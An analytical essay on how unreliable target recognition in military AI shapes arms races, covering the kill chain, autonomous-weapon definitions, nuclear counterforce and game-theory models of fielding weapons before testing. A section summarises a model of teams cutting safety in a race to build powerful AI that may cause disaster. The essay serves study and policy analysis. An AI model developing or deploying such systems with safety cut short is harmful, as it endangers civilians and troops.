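# How the limits of military AI in reliability and target identification affect arms competition between states

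## What military AI does in targeting, and what an arms race is

Military artificial intelligence is software, most of it built by machine learning, that armed forces use for work that once needed a person's judgement. Its uses range from forecasting when an engine will need repair to flying an aircraft in combat. In targeting, the software searches images and signals for military objects, labels them, recommends some for attack and, in certain weapons, carries out the attack. A Hoover Institution essay on AI in warfare describes how Russia, Ukraine and Israel have all used it to find and identify targets in war. The software also makes mistakes, and neither its makers nor its users can confidently predict them. Governments still compete over it, and how the mistakes affect that competition depends partly on the stage of an attack at which they occur.

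### From detection to attack

The think tank CNAS (2021) describes a military engagement as a series of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Armed forces call this series the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain". For example, a drone with a daylight camera and an infrared camera might fly over a tank under some trees, twenty kilometres behind a front line.

The drone's software scans each frame for patches that stand out from their surroundings by shape, heat or movement, and draws a box round one of them. This step, called detection, establishes only that something is there. In the next step, classification, the software compares the contents of the box with patterns it has learned from many labelled pictures, and returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.87". Software that does both is called automatic target recognition. The Hoover essay treats it as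 the source of nearly every other military use of AI, since most military problems begin with finding the target sooner than the enemy does. The model computes the score from the picture, and 0.87 means that 87 in every 100 such boxes hold a tank only if somebody has checked the scores against real tanks in similar conditions.

The next step is identification, which means deciding whether the tank belongs to the enemy, whether it still works, and whether the law and the commander's orders allow an attack on it. The picture shows little of this, so an analyst also needs to know where friendly units are, whether the tank has moved since yesterday, and who else is nearby. Software can help by putting those records side by side. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic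 detectors and social media posts, and can alert users when incoming data meet conditions they have set.

Next, a commander weighs the tank's military value against the harm that a strike might cause to civilians, picks a weapon and gives the order to attack. By then, decision support software may have ranked the tank against other targets and proposed the weapon. An autonomous weapon system attacks without a person deciding on the particular tank. Someone sends it into an area beforehand with a description of what it may hit, and it attacks when its sensor data match that description. During the attack, software may guide the munition and keep track of the tank if it starts to move. Afterwards, the recognition software may analyze the scene again to assess the damage.

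A single weapon can contain the whole targeting chain. The Hoover essay calls this a closed loop system. It considers a distributed system more likely, in which a remotely piloted drone recognises the target, software in a command centre matches thousands of targets to weapons, and a missile battery receives the firing order. An error at one step carries over to the next. If the drone's software labels a tractor as a tank, the command-centre software ranks it as a tank, and the officer who approves the strike reads "tank" on a screen rather than seeing the original picture.

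### Decision support, terminal guidance and autonomous weapons

A decision support system presents information on a screen. Wood and colleagues write that armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and more recently with patterns that machine learning finds in data. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, from October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on policy at the Pentagon, distinguish between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. They place decision support systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, in the targeting process. They maintain that such a system is not a weapon, because people decide whether to pass a recommended target to weapon operators.

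That is true by definition, but it leaves open how much the people actually decide. Wood and colleagues raise the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. An officer who approves every recommendation catches none of the software's errors before the strike.

Terminal guidance runs on board a drone or missile and steers it through the last stretch to a target, often one that a person has chosen. Much of its appeal is that it still works when jamming cuts the radio link, which makes a drone that needs a pilot useless. Wood and colleagues cite a Ukrainian manufacturer, TAF Drones, which advertises a "last mile" module that keeps a drone on its target after the link has gone, even if the target is moving. Transformer's March 2026 guide, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, describes a similar system in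 use in Ukraine, the AI-guided Bumblebee drone, which can complete a strike alone after a person selects the target.

An autonomous weapon system uses software to pick its individual targets. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines it as a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers weapons that a person watches and can stop. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A missile that an officer sends against a particular tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile is autonomous if it is sent to look for any tank of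 that model within ten kilometres.

The department bans neither kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, despite a widespread belief that American policy does. There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. A UN group of governmental experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), but Horowitz and Kahn note that the experts agreed on how to characterise these weapons, which falls short of a definition.

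The missile on the coast road also shows why Horowitz and Kahn want to replace the question "Is it autonomous?" with "How autonomous is it?", because the hardware is the same on both missions and only the orders differ. They treat autonomy as a spectrum of how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on the technology and how people choose to use it. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that some 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, which an operator can switch to automatic fire when more missiles are coming in than people can handle. Wood and colleagues describe the other end of the spectrum, "full mission autonomy", in which a system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan. Developers are pursuing it mainly for uncrewed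 aircraft that would fly beside piloted fighters.

How reliably a weapon identifies targets depends as much on where and how long it searches as on its software. The Phalanx fires at fast objects closing on a ship, and few harmless objects fit that description. A drone that roams over a town for half an hour encounters many objects its designers never considered.

### Vision models and language models

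Most weapons that recognise targets with AI run a narrow vision model, which takes in an image and returns boxes and labels from a fixed list. Because the model does only this, it is small enough to run on a computer that fits inside a drone. It has to run on board because a weapon that depended on a model in a distant data centre would stop working when it lost its connection, as the Transformer guide points out. The hardware can be ordinary. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial low-power computer, in the wreckage of a Russian drone from a strike in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times.

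Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text. Armed forces use them mainly in analysis and planning, where they can draft briefings, summarise reports and let staff query a database in plain English. Horowitz and Kahn see no clear operational value so far in putting one on a weapon. They also see a considerable drawback, because a model with broad abilities needs far more testing to show that the weapon works.

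Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The same is true of praise. Language models have improved very quickly, but that alone does not show that a drone's vision model has become better at telling a working tank from a burnt-out one.

### Reliability, and why identification is harder than detection

A system is reliable when it does what it is meant to do at a known rate under stated conditions. Suppose a vision model finds 95 of 100 tanks in summer trials on open grassland. In a pine forest in January, with netting over the tanks, it might find 90 or 40, and only a trial in those conditions would show which. The Department of Defense applies the same idea in its AI principles, which call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses.

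The Hoover essay attributes the difficulty to AI being probabilistic, whereas traditional programs are deterministic and always give the same output for the same input. But a vision model will also ordinarily give the same label if it is fed the same frame twice. The uncertainty is about whether the label is right. The essay adds, more accurately, that errors become more likely the further an input departs from the training data. Engineers call that departure distribution shift, and war produces a lot of it through smoke, snow, damage, improvised armour and vehicles that nobody had seen when the training set was put together.

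The amount of data used to train a weapon does not show how often it will pick the wrong object, which is what a commander needs to know. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an algorithm that reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that 800,000 frames would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. Their conversion is a rough guide, since carefully chosen stills can hold far more variety than continuous footage.

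The enemy also affects how often a weapon fails. The Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, along with unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and it wants weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". A failure rate from last year's trials can therefore be out of date because the enemy has since adapted. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Governments therefore choose how much unreliability to accept, and pressure from a rival may change that choice.

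Identification suffers most from these problems. A model can correctly detect and classify a tank under trees, and the attack can still be a mistake. The tank may be a wreck from last month, an inflatable decoy with a heater inside, or one's own, which is a real difficulty in a war like Ukraine's, where both armies drive tanks of the same Soviet designs. In each case the image can be practically identical to that of a live enemy tank, so a better image classifier would not remove the error. A second sensor, a record of movement, or a signal from friendly vehicles might. Horowitz gives a starker case in his interview with Schneider. A pilot fires a radar-hunting missile, and its seeker switches on some distance away and correctly detects a radar. The missile destroys the radar, but nothing in that process reveals whether the radar stood on the roof of a school or a hospital.

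### Arms races and crises

An arms race is a competition between two or more states for armed forces that are superior in numbers, technology or both. It has no fixed end point, and each side judges its forces against the other's. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships in the years before 1914. Many arms races arise from a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Military spending can therefore rise even if neither side wants a war.

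Scholars disagree on whether arms races are associated with war. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money, soured relations and made war more likely, but that arming can be the right policy for a state that wants only security. One of his conditions is that new technology is making obsolete the weapons in which the state had an advantage. Governments that believe AI is doing this have a reason to compete that does not depend on aggression or miscalculation.

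Crisis stability is the absence of strong incentives to strike first during a confrontation between rivals. It is low when each side believes that whoever fires first will destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Inadvertent escalation is a widening of conflict that no side intended, whether it follows from deliberate acts or accidents. This could happen if an automated air defence shot down a patrol aircraft it had misclassified as a missile.

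A state could count its rival's battleships, which were hard to hide, but it cannot observe the error rate of a rival's vision model. Even the model's owner may know that rate only for the conditions of the last trial. A state in an arms race may therefore overestimate both its rival's capability and its own. A commander who doubts a weapon can leave it in the depot, but a government that expects its rival to field the weapon first can order its deployment anyway. The question is how states compete when nobody, including their own armed forces, can fully trust the weapons.

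## The case that unreliable AI restrains military competition

A weapon that misses wastes ammunition and alerts the enemy, and one that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy's kills soldiers on its own side. Commanders therefore have practical reasons, apart from law or ethics, to hold back software they do not trust. On this view, poor reliability restrains competition in two ways. It slows the adoption of AI, so rivals modernise their forces at an ordinary pace. It also stops leaders from believing that they could find and destroy an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal in one attack. Several scholars each make only part of this case, and most of them also see dangers in military AI.

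### Why doubts about reliability slow adoption

The premise of this case is that "militaries want their systems to work", as Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that modern armed forces test new systems strictly, and that a system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. He says a key obstacle to the American military's adoption of AI is the fear that nobody can fully validate it in critical systems. He also expects some friction, because political leaders who foresee wars at machine speed may press reluctant officers to adopt AI faster.

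Horowitz makes this argument about nuclear forces, where a single error could start a war. The argument is weaker when errors do less damage. An army that buys thousands of small drones can lose many of them to bad software and still gain from the rest, so its commanders may accept a failure rate that would rule out the same software for missile warning.

In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, judged deep neural networks immature in reliability and questioned whether the usual methods of checking software would work on them. It saw this as a potential roadblock to their military use. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites this judgement and adds that military specifications often produce equipment tougher than its commercial equivalents, even if that makes it larger, heavier or harder to use. A military used to such standards will be slow to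 accept a model that nobody knows how to certify.

### Scharre's argument against the arms race label

If such doubts hold adoption back, military spending should grow at an ordinary rate. Paul Scharre, who led the team that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that it does. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which rivalry between states of roughly comparable power, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, makes them all raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, reaching as high as 20 or 25.

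Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on power and policy, but argues that they do not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. He also objects to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

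The small share matters because Wallace's test applies to total military spending. If the United States had doubled its $5 billion of AI spending in a single year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 per cent. But this also means the test would miss a race confined to AI. AI spending could double three years running, to $40 billion, while the rest of the budget grew normally, and total growth would still stay below 10 per cent. The $5 billion also leaves out the cost of buying and running weapons that contain AI. The dispute is also partly about definitions, since the term "arms race" fits more easily under a looser one.

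Low budgets also do not show that unreliability caused the restraint. Scharre lists other obstacles to fielding AI at the Pentagon, including data, computing infrastructure, contracting and funding. A determined government could remove several of these without making the software more reliable. He still sees danger in the competition, which he calls a security dilemma, and warns that the belief in a race could itself lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

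### An adoption competition

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition" over who first learns to use AI well. As evidence that this was not an arms race, he said that AI made up about 1 per cent of US defence spending.

That figure is older than the interview and does not describe the budgets of 2026. Scharre was recalling a count that Bloomberg had made "a couple years ago", and he added that the Pentagon has no good answer of its own. Rodriguez's written summary presents the figure as the current share. It may be the 0.7 per cent from his 2021 article, rounded up.

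Scharre's argument about time does not depend on the figure. If the leading American and Chinese laboratories are six to twelve months apart, he said, but the US military is five years behind the frontier, which he considered a charitable estimate, or ten, a one-year lead in the laboratory makes no difference on the battlefield. A government then has less reason to answer each of its rival's new models with a larger one, because its own forces have not yet absorbed what they already have. Scharre also found Chinese officers sceptical of AI and keen to keep people supervising it, although he worries that China's armed forces may take more risks because they feel behind.

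A government that thinks it is five years behind the available technology might decide to catch up in one year, so the lag does not guarantee restraint.

### Why war lacks the data and judgment that automation needs

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, gives a reason for slow adoption that would remain even if bureaucracies sped up. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, including recognising an object in an image. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having. In the case of the tank under the trees, the label "tank" is a prediction and the decision to attack is a judgment, so a more accurate label does not settle whether to attack.

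Machine learning has made prediction easier. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that this raises the value of good data and clear judgment, which businesses can often supply but armies at war often cannot. An enemy also has a strong incentive to corrupt the data or fight in ways the training set did not cover.

Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. Programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had fixed military software in the field in Vietnam and on Navy ships, but a missile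 war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Lindsay grants that machine learning seems less brittle than the older kind of AI Parnas was writing about, but replies that combat is still infrequent, complex and unpredictable, whichever method programmers use.

Lindsay then applies to war eight conditions that, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, make a task suitable for machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback on success, and a pattern to learn that does not change quickly. War makes all of these hard to meet. Each war has features that earlier ones lacked, goals shift during the fighting, and both sides keep adapting. If AI speeds up combat, as many expect, the pattern will change even faster. War meets another condition, tolerance for error, fairly easily because commanders expect some bombs to miss.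 This counts against the restraint view, which depends on commanders finding the errors unacceptable.

Armed forces already use automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack. Lindsay attributes their success to stable tasks, and argues that automation works where doctrine, standard procedures and shared data have turned part of war into a well-defined problem, as they have for the Phalanx gun. Lindsay expects AI to be most promising in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, and thinks fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) similarly concludes that AI will improve short-term intelligence forecasts without ending strategic surprises. It argues that states often lack the data they would need to avoid surprise, partly because of spoofing and corrupted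 records.

If this is right, AI will not soon let one great power overwhelm another. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict friction and controversy instead of "decisive shifts in military power" in their abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). A state that expects no decisive shift has less reason to fear a rival's AI programme.

But governments may expect one anyway. Lindsay predicts that commercial successes will raise hopes for military AI, encourage paranoia about the balance of power and increase defence spending. His argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt what AI can achieve in war than to expect states to limit their spending on it. It supports restraint only if governments learn from their disappointments, and he observes that they have been repeating this cycle of hope and disappointment for more than 50 years.

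### Why unreliable identification protects nuclear deterrence

Parnas's objection applies most strongly to a system that must work the first time against an enemy who can change tactics that day. A disarming first strike, an attempt to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, has to work under those conditions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of the other's weapons would survive such a strike to retaliate. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. States protect their weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by hiding them on submarines and on trucks that move.

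A nuclear first strike requires nearly perfect target identification. Suppose a country hides 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker's software has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has about an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50 (0.95^50), and on average misses two or three. The chance of finding them all rises to about 60 per cent if the software is 99 per cent likely to find each launcher, and to about 95 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent likely. A 95 per cent identification rate would be good in a tank battle, but a nuclear attacker with that rate would probably face retaliation.

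Decoys further increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. If the defender adds 150 decoys and the software mistakes 30 per cent of them for launchers, the attacker has 45 false targets alongside some 47 real ones, and needs about twice as many weapons. Small arsenals are less protected. If the defender has only ten launchers, software that finds each with 95 per cent probability has a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. In practice the misses would not be independent, since one new kind of camouflage could hide half the force at once.

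Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is eroding this protection, so states are losing their ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Counterforce attacks aim to disarm an enemy by destroying its nuclear weapons. The abstract of a talk with the same title attributes the change to more accurate weapons, which make hardening less effective, and to better remote sensing, which makes concealment less effective. Lieber and Press think this helps explain why nuclear-armed states still compete, and they want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

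AI could take this further. Horowitz describes how drones might watch mobile launchers while algorithms combine several kinds of intelligence fast enough to track the launchers in almost real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect passing submarines.

Edward Geist doubts that more sensors and computers will give an attacker the certainty it needs. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name, gives his two main reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, whether through faulty sensors or enemy deception, and software needs a theory of which data to ignore. It cannot get that theory from the data, because any further data would be just as doubtful. Second, many different situations on the ground can fit the same sensor readings. If satellites show 50 objects, each of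 which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a quadrillion possible combinations. More data rules out some of them, but in the worst case the computing needed to reconcile the data grows faster than the computing available.

Lin adds that the result about computing applies to the worst case, while most battlefields may be easier, and that approximate answers take far less work than perfect ones. Easier battlefields and approximate answers could help an ordinary commander a good deal. They help less with a disarming strike, because the defender will try to create the worst case and an approximate answer may leave a few launchers intact.

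Geist's most persuasive point is that a state that sees its missiles becoming easier to find will develop countermeasures. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures on them in private. When radar made bombers visible, air forces responded with jamming, chaff and low flying. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's proposed "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, spoofed signals and false radar images. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this idea with the fear that AI will make disarming strikes possible.

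An attacker also faces physical obstacles. Horowitz points out that it must track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Underwater drones are limited in size and power and have difficulty communicating. He considers it unclear whether AI will undermine second-strike forces on land or at sea. Lieber and Press may well be right that hiding these forces is getting harder, but the attacker still needs near-perfect results because the defender needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate.

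Better target identification could therefore weaken crisis stability. Software that distinguishes working launchers from decoys more reliably might spare civilians in a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis it would give its owner a reason to strike first and the other side a reason to fire before it lost its weapons. It could also make states doubt their second-strike forces, and Horowitz expects states with such doubts to be more willing to integrate AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely.

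The protection also depends on what leaders believe. Horowitz describes periods of hype, when people overestimate how effective a technology is. A leader who does so might attempt a first strike that was bound to fail. The defender, who cannot observe the attacker's error rate, might fear such a strike even if nobody was planning one. Unreliable identification therefore makes a crisis more stable only when both sides know about it. The benefit also applies only to the search for weapons, since unreliable early-warning software could report an attack that never happened.

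### What would refute the view

The claim about pace would fail if armed forces widely fielded AI weapons that they knew to be unreliable. Strong evidence of this would be mass deployment in places where errors could kill friendly troops or civilians, after officials had seen trials or combat records that showed frequent misidentification. Large orders alone would not be enough, because a weapon may do a narrow job dependably, as the Phalanx does, or improve on what it replaces. A guided drone that hits its target four times in ten may still be better than a piloted one that hits two in ten. The claim about nuclear stability would fail if, for example, software could keep track of mobile launchers despite decoys and jamming, or if a government prepared a first strike because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its software could do so.

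## The case that competition puts unreliable weapons into service

A government may deploy targeting software that its army distrusts if it thinks waiting is more dangerous. Suppose two rival states are each developing a drone that recognises tanks. One has finished summer trials on open ground and wants to repeat them in forest and snow, which would take until February. In September its intelligence service reports that the rival may field a similar drone by November. The government must now weigh the drone's error rate in winter, which it can only guess, against the risk of facing enemy drones with none of its own. If it cancels the winter trials and deploys early, the rival has the same reason to cancel its trials. If both do so, by December each army has drones that nobody has tested in snow, and neither has a lead.

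Paul Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. According to this argument, officers want weapons that work, but fear of a rival can outweigh that wish. For the argument to hold, governments must fear being second, and testing must take long enough to matter militarily. That fear must lead them to shorten tests, although it could instead lead them to spend more on testing ranges and engineers. The rival must then shorten its tests too.

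### From the 2015 letter to AI-powered weapons

In July 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes their warning that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". The warning covers only the first step of the case, in which one state's programme frightens others into starting their own. It doesn't show that the weapons would be unreliable, because states could in principle run such a race with well-tested ones.

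Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the competition would be hard to slow. They expect the most trouble when a new technology that promises clear military advantages seems close. Rivals then try especially hard to get ahead, or at least not to fall behind, and they speculate about what they cannot observe. Autonomy would also spread easily because it is largely software, which spies can steal and anyone can copy. Civilian industry supplies much of the hardware, and when they wrote, the price of lidar units, the laser sensors on self-driving cars, had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. States with low standards could therefore build crude weapons, and more careful states might have to compete with them.

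In March 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States did not intend to let machines decide to kill, but that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Two months later, in a speech that Scharre quotes, he asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions "even if they're bad". A fast weapon can thus put pressure on the other side even if it is unreliable.

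Altmann and Sauer also doubt that testing can ever be complete. Neither side can rehearse a battle between two swarms of autonomous drones, because neither has the other's software. They compare this with two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Either program would presumably have passed a test on its own. If the most dangerous faults appear only when rival systems meet, another six months of trials reduces the risk by less than a government might hope, so it has less reason to wait.

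Two points weaken their argument. They acknowledge that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people in charge. And if software is as easy to copy as they say, rivals can soon catch up, so a state gains less by skipping tests to get ahead.

Michael Horowitz examined speed in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". In a talk described in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he traced the effects of autonomous weapons to two features, faster operation and less human control over choices on the battlefield. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory but also quicker defeat. A government that expects to lose within days has more reason to deploy such weapons before testing is finished than one that expects a long war, because it would have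 no time to make up for a late start during the fighting.

The argument has since moved from autonomy in general to machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Kanaka Rajan's research group at Harvard, covers what it calls AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems, including some decision support systems. It argues that nobody knows how much these systems would matter in a major war, and that policymakers may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. Rivals can then treat each other's investments as a reason to invest more.

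They also explain why the resulting weapons might fail. Engineers might train a model on pictures from many climates but run its field trials only in temperate parts of Europe. Repeatedly adjusting the model to do well in those trials can make it worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes, and the trials would not reveal the fault. They even worry that governments might seek out a conflict to test their systems in. Their examples of failure are mostly scenarios, so the paper explains how racing could produce bad weapons but doesn't measure how often it has. A later section covers evidence that governments have shortened their tests.

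### Why the belief in a race can be enough

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race, but he makes one of the best-known arguments that competition puts unreliable weapons into service. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), which introduces an article he wrote for Foreign Affairs, says the main danger is the perception of a race, which could prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems. The two positions are compatible because a government that thinks its rival is about to deploy will cut the same tests whether or not it is right.

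He also answers the objection that armed forces adopt AI too slowly for this to happen, arguing that slow programmes can still skip important steps. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight. Schedule pressure also cut short the testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Testers completed only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors, and in April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 American service members.

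The Osprey is good evidence that a military will skip tests when time is short, even with its own people on board, but weaker evidence that foreign competition causes this. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre does not describe any rival state racing to build a similar aircraft. He also stresses that officials did not knowingly accept the 30 deaths from four crashes during development. They did not know how dangerous the aircraft was, because the tests were meant to find that out.

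The belief in a race can also change how much risk counts as acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers use a supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI, and that adversaries could exploit the resulting flaws. But their own historical example suggests that a state can compete hard and still set strict standards, at least for technology that could devastate its own territory. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed the first formal methods of risk analysis for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

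### A game of early fielding

A simple game shows that the choice to field a weapon early depends heavily on who suffers from its errors. Two states, A and B, each choose between testing a weapon fully and fielding it early. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one fields early, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both field early, each gets 2, since neither gains a lead and both have worse weapons. A state that fields early also loses *k*, the harm it suffers from its own weapon's errors, such as dead soldiers and failed missions. The numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing matter. The table gives A's payoff first.

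| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *k* |
| A fields early | 4 − *k*, 1 | 2 − *k*, 2 − *k* |

Suppose *k* is 0.4. If B tests, A gets 3.6 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If B fields early, A gets 1.6 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Early fielding is better for A in both cases, and B's position is identical, so both field early and get 1.6 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose *k* is 1.5. Early fielding gives A 2.5 against 3 for testing if B tests, and 0.5 against 1 if B fields early. Both states therefore test, even without a treaty or trust between them. The better choice switches from early fielding to testing as *k* rises past 1, where the two are equally good.

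Those who expect restraint, such as Horowitz when he writes that militaries want their systems to work, are in effect saying that *k* is large. That is plausible for missile warning and for weapons that operate close to friendly troops. But a government loses little when its cheap drone attacks the wrong tractor behind enemy lines. Killing the farmer adds to *k* only if the government then faces some penalty through courts, allies, voters or publicity. Without such penalties, *k* stays low however many civilians its weapons kill. The same government might therefore test its missile-warning software for years but its drones for only a month before using them in war.

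Armed forces also tolerate some harm to themselves. Scharre reports that accidents unrelated to combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the forces. He calls this "business as usual", and it suggests that *k* may be lower than civilians would expect.

A government must also estimate *k* before running the tests that would reveal it. During a period of hype like those Horowitz describes, a state might field a weapon early because it believes *k* is 0.5 when it is 2. He also describes a "trust gap", in which people underrate a system that has become good. A state that did this would keep testing a weapon that was ready.

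In this version of the game, A's best choice does not depend on what it believes about B. Modeling Scharre's point about perception requires slightly different numbers. Suppose that a state caught without the weapon gets 0 instead of 1, because a fast war leaves it no time to recover. Fielding early is now the better choice against a rival that fields early if *k* is below 2, and against a rival that tests if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1.5, each state's best choice is whatever it thinks the other is more likely to do. An inaccurate intelligence report could then reduce each state's payoff from 3 to 0.5. Reassurance could have an equally large effect, whereas it would have none in the original game with a low *k*.

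### Racing to the Precipice

The game offers only two choices, to test or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets competitors choose how much safety to give up. The players are teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

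A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a closer rival makes it less careful. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.4. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability 0.4 and the follower gets half of that, also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.05 and the same enmity,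 the leader's safety level would be only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or no team knows any capability, even its own. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when no capabilities are known, 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and 42 per cent when all are public. With five teams, the risk rises to 60 per cent when no capabilities are known and 67 per cent when all are public. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger *μ*, because skill then matters more and skimping on precautions gains a team less.

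Public knowledge of capabilities can be less risky than private knowledge, though. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56 per cent when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, because a strong team expects to win anyway, so the danger comes from contests in which every team is weak. Public knowledge makes close contests the source of danger, including those between strong teams.

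### How decisive the race is

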